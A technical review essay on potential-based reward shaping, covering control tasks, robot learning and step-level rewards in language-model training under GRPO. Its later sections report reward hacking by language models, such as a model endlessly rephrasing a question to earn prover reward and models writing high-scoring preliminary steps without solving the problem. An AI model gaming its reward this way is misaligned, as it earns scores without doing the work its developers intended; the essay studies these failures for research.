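Adding a constant to a potential can make shaping fail, even though it doesn't change how the potential ranks states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested this with a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. The experiments shifted the potential so that every ordinary step earned an extra constant reward b, with ten training runs per setting.

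In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, for up to 500 steps. The potential was highest when the pole stood upright. With b at or below zero, the agent learned faster than without shaping and found a better policy. With b above zero, its test performance stayed close to zero.

The rule that terminal potentials must be zero may explain this. At γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 lowers every nonterminal potential by 100, so the agent immediately earns a shaping reward of about 100 when it drops the pole. Balancing is still worth more in the long run, but the agent has to learn this from much smaller rewards spread over many steps.

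The second task was Mountain Car, in which the agent must rock a weak car up a hill and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the tested constants, 0 and 1, and 1 worked best. This is also the recommended value in theory, because it cancels the step penalty.

Neither task included direct shaping, so we can't use the results to rank the two forms. But they do show a problem for studies that compare them, because the same advice with the same guarantee either beat an unshaped learner or failed completely, depending on one constant. If a researcher tries a single potential and finds it slow, that may be due more to the constant than to potential-based shaping.

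### Potentials taken from videos

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman, 2020) reports a much larger gain in speed than the humanoid benchmark did. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged model with muscles, taken from a 2017 competition, to run a course with small obstacles. The potential was higher when the model's knees and feet were closer to positions taken from a video of a runner.

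Both agents learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as the unshaped one, and it was still clearly ahead after 24 hours. Each result comes from five runs. The unshaped agent was a strong baseline, since Malysheva and colleagues had built it from techniques used by the competition's top ten entries and improved it further.

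However, they chose the potential by experiment, first comparing videos of a cartoon character, a computer game character and a real person, then trying three distance formulas with the best video. The final comparison used the best combination and did not count the training time spent finding it. The result shows what a well-chosen potential can do, but probably overstates what a designer would gain from a first attempt.

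Malysheva and colleagues also tested poor advice by replacing the human runner with their own unshaped agent as it was after 12 hours of training. The new agent learned about as fast as the unshaped one had, and after 20 hours it ran more than twice as fast as the agent it had learned from. This fits the guarantee that bad advice does not limit the final policy. But they did not test a direct reward for similar positions, which might also have let the new agent outrun the one it imitated.

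Even a perfect potential does not always produce a measurable gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO on a trading game whose optimal values can be calculated, and used those values as the potential. In five pairs of runs matched on initial weights and market data, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping improved the payoff in only three pairs. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a loss.

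### A straight line or a path around the lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, made a more controlled comparison, although on much smaller tasks. Their agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal, passing through a single gap in either a wall or a line of deadly lava. It sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells and has no memory. They trained PPO for three million steps per run, with ten runs per condition, and fixed the main comparisons and statistical tests before training.

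One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. A direct bonus rewarded the agent whenever the straight-line potential rose but didn't penalize it when the potential fell, which is the same mistake as in the bicycle's reward. The table shows the average success rate over all of training, where 1 would mean success from the start.

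| Shaping | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Direct bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the direct bonus learned either task. They moved in loops because stepping back and forth between two cells forever earns a return of about 2.0, comparable to that of walking to the goal. Potential-based shaping with the same distance information did not have this problem.

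This is clear evidence against that bonus, but not against direct shaping in general. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the bonus at only one weight. At a tenth of that weight, endless looping would earn about 0.2, while reaching the goal in 20 steps would earn about 0.8 from the task alone. A designer who noticed the loops would presumably reduce the bonus or add a penalty for retreating, and the experiment tests neither change.

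The choice of potential also mattered a great deal. In the lava task, agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential guided them through it and outperformed both no shaping and the straight-line potential with either size of view, although its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The designer computed this potential from a complete map that the agent could not see, so it gave the agent extra information.

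With the 5 × 5 view in the wall task, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower than no shaping (p = 0.002). Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every unshaped agent did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward a negative potential gives for standing still. They shifted the potential by a constant to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed. They suggested that the critic may have been unable to learn the remainder from such a small view, or that reward normalisation caused the trouble, but tested neither explanation.

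Agents trained with potentials also died more often early in training. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned a straight-line shaping reward of about 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the terminal value of zero. The best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Dying is never the best policy under the shaped reward, but these early deaths would still be a problem for a real robot that has to survive its training.

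### One learned score, used in both forms

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested both forms on simulated robot arms. They showed pairs of images to a vision language model and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a second network on the answers to produce a score. One condition added such a score directly to the true reward, and another used it as a potential. They used soft actor-critic as the base learner and ran each condition five times.

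Potential-based and direct shaping brought similar improvements on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others, pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, using the score directly as a reward interfered with learning, while using it as a potential gave better results than the true reward alone. The language model's answers for the button were only 59% correct, so the learned score was unreliable, and direct shaping makes such errors part of the agent's objective.

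The comparison also included a hand-written direct reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the object. The learned potential beat this reward on the button task. On the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, where the language model's answers were no better than guessing, the potential helped only slightly and the hand-written reward did much better. A direct reward based on good advice can therefore easily beat a potential based on bad advice, despite the potential's policy invariance guarantee. Müller and Kudenko did not test a potential built from the hand-written reward, which would have separated the effect of the form of shaping from the effect of the quality of the advice.

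The two uses of the learned score also differed in scale. For the potential, the score was squeezed into a range from 0 to 0.9 to keep it below the goal reward of 1. The paper does not report similar tuning of the score's weight when it was added directly to the reward, and a smaller weight might have done less harm.

A separate test on the door task replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, with 20 agents trained per setting. Even when every answer was wrong, agents trained with the resulting potential still learned the task, though they started slowly. The test did not train any agents with direct rewards, so it does not show how much better potentials tolerate errors than direct rewards do.

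*Rewarding DINO* (2026) also used a learned visual reward as a potential, with PPO on eight robot-arm tasks. Most of the tasks were solved only with this potential or a hand-written dense reward, and one was not solved by any method. The paper states that the policy invariance guarantee does not apply because the reward model observes only part of the state. That seems too cautious, since the potentials still cancel if the program uses the same number for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it. As in the drawer and door tests, the comparison with the dense reward changes both the advice and its form.

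### A humanoid that climbs

In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) used a reward without the potential form to train a humanoid to climb platforms up to 0.8 m high, about 114% of its leg length. Their "ratchet" reward is 0 on steps where the robot exceeds its best progress so far in that episode and −1 on all other steps, so the robot earns nothing extra by retreating and advancing again over the same ground. In simulation, the climbing policy succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 trials.

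Wang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. A direct penalty for distance from the target failed under the normal safety penalties. With weaker penalties, the robot reached the platform by jumping, using forces too high for a real robot. They also tried rewarding the decrease in distance from one step to the next, which amounts to potential-based shaping with γ = 1. With this reward, the robot got stuck at the edge of the platform, repeatedly backing away and slowly advancing again.

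The reported explanation is that the robot could accumulate reward for progress without ever climbing. This can't be right if the reward was exactly the difference in distance, because each retreat would subtract as much reward as the next advance added. Either the program treated retreats differently, or the robot was stuck for another reason, such as the penalties for hard contact.

The alternatives used the same weights and settings as the ratchet reward, except that the run that led to jumping had weaker safety penalties. This keeps the comparison simple but doesn't give each reward its best chance, because a difference in distance over one step is much smaller than a penalty of 1. The 1,000 trials measure how reliably a trained policy climbs. Measuring how reliably training produces such a policy would require repeating the training with different random seeds.

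## Step-level rewards in language model training

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve maths problems, write code and operate software. The true reward usually comes only at the end. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program then checks the result and gives, for example, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and γ is usually 1.

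An outcome reward is given for the finished answer, and a process reward is given for an intermediate step, such as one line of a calculation or one use of a search tool. When a trained model supplies the scores, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls it an outcome reward model if it scores only the complete solution and a process reward model if it scores each step.

A language model can earn more step-level reward by padding its answer with extra steps. If each plausible-looking step earned a direct reward of 0.1 and a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer with 20 steps would earn 2 in total, while a correct answer with three steps would earn 1.3. The model can't collect reward by returning to earlier states, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles, because every token makes the text longer and no state comes up twice.

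### A constant that drops out

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Every token in the answer gets this same number, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line is penalised for its correct lines too. This is the main reason developers want process rewards.

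With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards along any answer sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All the answers in a group share the same prompt, so this constant is the same for each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3. Shaping changes the scores to 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7, and subtracting their mean gives 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the same as without shaping.

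| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Shaped total | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Advantage after shaping | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |

The potential has no effect on training, whatever values it assigns to the intermediate states. If all four answers are wrong, every shaped total is −0.3 and every advantage is zero, so shaping also doesn't help with prompts that the model never solves. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives the same cancellation for any reward that the whole group shares.

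If the potential is not zero at the end of an answer, its final value stays in the total reward and can differ between answers. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a shaping reward of this kind, whose potential is a score for the quality of the reasoning. Under GRPO, the shaping reduces to a bonus equal to the finished answer's score. This bonus can make one correct answer worth more than another, so it doesn't leave all optimal policies optimal. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) redistributes reward among the successful answers, without using potentials, according to how uncertain the model was while writing them. The group's total reward stays the same. The paper argues that the distortion from this redistribution disappears, but the argument assumes that the model's uncertainty becomes equal across successful answers as training goes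 on.

### Credit for single steps

A potential can matter only if the steps of one answer get different amounts of credit. Suppose answer 2, which is wrong, has three steps. The potential is 0.3 at the prompt, 0.8 after a good first step, 0.1 after a mistake in the second step and 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are +0.5, −0.7 and −0.1, which add up to −0.3.

If a learner credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, shaping adds −0.3, −0.8 and −0.1 to the totals for the three steps. These are the negatives of the potentials before each step, so the potential is again only a baseline.

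A learner can instead credit each step only with its own shaping reward. Added to the answer's GRPO advantage of −1, this gives −0.5 for the good first step, −1.7 for the mistake and −1.1 for the last step. Developers want this step-by-step credit, which is much closer to what a teacher would give. But it works by no longer counting the later penalties against the first step, so the potentials don't cancel. The policy invariance guarantee depends on that cancellation, and without it the model learns to prefer whatever raises Φ.

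One exception is when Φ is the model's own exact chance of success. The change in Φ is then the step's true advantage, and adding it to the outcome reward makes the average update larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a model's own advantages add nothing to an outcome reward, although in practice they can reduce noise.

GRPO also handles ordinary rewards at intermediate stages badly. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's baseline estimates only the value of the starting state. This baseline is correct for a single answer with an outcome reward, but when an agent earns rewards over several turns, the error grows with each turn.

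### Spreading the final reward over the tokens

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their method provides step-level credit while preserving policy invariance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each complete response. Chan and colleagues split this score among the response's tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the final calculation.

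Their proof defines the potential as the final score times the share of attention on the tokens written so far. A potential has to be a fixed number for each state, but this one depends on how the response ends. It also equals the full score at the end, when it should be zero. However, the shares add up to 1, so every response earns the same total as before, and the ranking of complete responses doesn't change.

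The dependence on the ending can still distort training. Suppose two endings to a half-written response both lead to a score of 10. Half of the attention is on the text already written with the first ending, but only a fifth with the second. The endings therefore receive rewards of 5 and 8, so training that credits each token with the rewards that follow it will favor the second ending, although the two are equally good.

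The measured gains were nevertheless substantial on one task. Over ten runs in which GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews, the method reached the best reward of standard training in fewer than half the steps. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55, compared with 5.78 for standard training. Splitting the score equally among all tokens gave 6.44, so most of that gain came from spreading out the reward rather than from the attention weighting. On a summarisation task, the difference was within the margin of error. *SCAR* (2025) later replaced the attention weights, which it calls a heuristic, with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a reward according to each part's marginal contribution.

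### Progress as another model would see it

Setlur and colleagues also start from potentials, but use a second model, called the prover. The process reward for a step is the change in the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% afterwards, the step earns 0.2. A prover that can solve the problem from any step, or from none, is not useful because its chance of success hardly changes. The best provers were moderately strong, and sometimes weaker than the model being trained.

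Over a whole answer, the step-by-step changes in the prover's chance of success add up to the outcome minus its chance of success on the prompt. A method that scored only whole answers would therefore get no new information from these changes. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own change, so the choice of prover can affect what the model learns, and policy invariance is no longer guaranteed. Their theorem guarantees improvement only if the changes differ between steps and don't conflict too strongly with the changes in the trained model's own chance of success.

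Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition maths problems. With process rewards, training was five to six times as sample-efficient as with outcome rewards alone, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The efficiency comparison counts only reinforcement learning iterations, not the many solutions they first had to sample to train the scoring model.

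They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, which amounts to direct shaping with the same information. With strong provers, the model learned to rephrase the question repeatedly and never solved it. Each rephrasing earned nearly the full reward because it left the prover almost certain to succeed.

### Faster per update, slower per hour

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists convergence "5–50× faster" among the theoretical guarantees of potential-based shaping, but the theorem does not cover speed. Even a measured speed-up depends on which quantity the experimenter counts.

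Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each answer into six segments and had the model finish it four times from every cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this added 1.5 percentage points of accuracy over plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But the extra endings made up 91% of the text the model generated. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the process reward.

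Singh and colleagues also tried fewer sampled endings and a learned critic, which predicts the chance of success without generating extra text. The table shows the difference in accuracy from plain GRPO, in percentage points, over 12 runs for the sampled endings and 24 for the critic.

| Source of step-level credit | Same number of tokens | Same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four endings per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
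| Two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, predicted success as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The method in the last row is the closest to exact potential-based shaping, because it subtracts a state's predicted value from the final reward. For the same number of tokens, it was slightly ahead, but only at the final evaluation, and fitting the critic took more time than it saved.

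These results don't refute Setlur and colleagues, because the scores came from the model's own success rate, which in theory can only reduce noise. The models were also small and their answers short. An earlier method, VinePPO, used a similar estimate with nine endings per step and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Singh and colleagues adopted only part of that method.

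Choosing the prompts helped more. Training on prompts that the model was predicted to solve about half the time added 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another for the same number of tokens, but gave no significant gain on four others. Even this gain was modest, and plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it.

### Agents with many turns

Process rewards may be more useful for agents that act over many turns, where a long failed attempt can obscure a good action. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several attempts at the same task. A state's potential is the average return of all the attempts that passed through it, and an action's credit is the change in potential, standardised against other actions from the same state. In a simulated household, an agent that opened the right cabinet and later wandered off still gets credit for opening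 it. The method needs no extra model or attempts.

Zheng and colleagues say that they use potentials as a training signal without policy invariance. They report strong results on household and shopping tasks. Their formula gives the potentials the most weight when every attempt fails. But every potential is then zero, apart from any penalties for invalid actions, so the method can't help until at least one attempt succeeds.

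*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards coding agents for changes in potential as they find the relevant code and pass more tests. An agent that breaks working code is penalised before it can be rewarded for the repair. However, the method clips large changes in test results, with different limits for gains and losses, so the penalty and the later reward may not cancel. It then adds credit from later steps and a penalty for badly formatted output. *TACO* (2026), on tool use, includes the full invariance proof for γ = 1 but calls it a "soundness argument", not an end-to-end guarantee, because the implementation applies the reward to groups of whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation and only approximates the value of each state.

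Normalisation can do far more damage than that caveat suggests. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. It could add at most 0.1 over an episode, while completing the task earned 10, so it looked harmless.

But in a group where every attempt fails, the rewards differ mainly because of the bonuses. If four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if the first and last attempts had succeeded. Making every bonus ten times smaller would not change these advantages.

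All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up with almost perfect predictions but completed almost nothing. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the bonus. An end potential of zero would probably not have prevented the collapse, because the program normalised single steps instead of episode totals. The potential also scored the agent's own predictions, so the classical theorem didn't apply in any case. Wang's paper is a single-author preprint, but the cancellation follows from simple algebra.

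### Why DeepSeek-R1 left process rewards out

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known case of developers trying process reward models and dropping them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts their reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model earns high scores without doing what the developers want. Retraining the reward model complicates the whole process.

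The developers instead used GRPO with simple rules that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reward hacking occurred with another learned reward, for helpfulness, and that performance on complex reasoning could suffer as a result. The developers also added a reward for keeping to a single language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks but its output easier to read. They wanted that behaviour in the finished model, like the engineers who reward a robot for walking upright.

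Later work answers some of these objections. For agents, each action can count as a step, and Singh and colleagues cut the text at fixed positions. Another method samples many endings from a step and counts how often they reach a correct answer, so nobody has to judge the step itself, but this takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns step rewards from complete attempts, without anyone labelling the steps. It also found that rewarding single tokens worked less well than rewarding whole steps.

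*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking to adding up step scores. In its experiments, a model trained on the sum learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts and never get to the solution. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, another step worth 0.9 raises the sum from 1.3 to 2.2 but leaves the minimum at −0.5. Training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the performance of training on outcome rewards in about 30% of the training steps.

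This weakens the claim that hacking is inevitable, but using the minimum did not eliminate hacking. Some models learned to write answers with one step or none. The best result came from adding true outcome rewards for 10% of the problems. The minimum is also not a potential, so there is no proof that it preserves the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

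Another option is to fade out the process reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a process reward of fixed weight. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened this problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained without a process reward.
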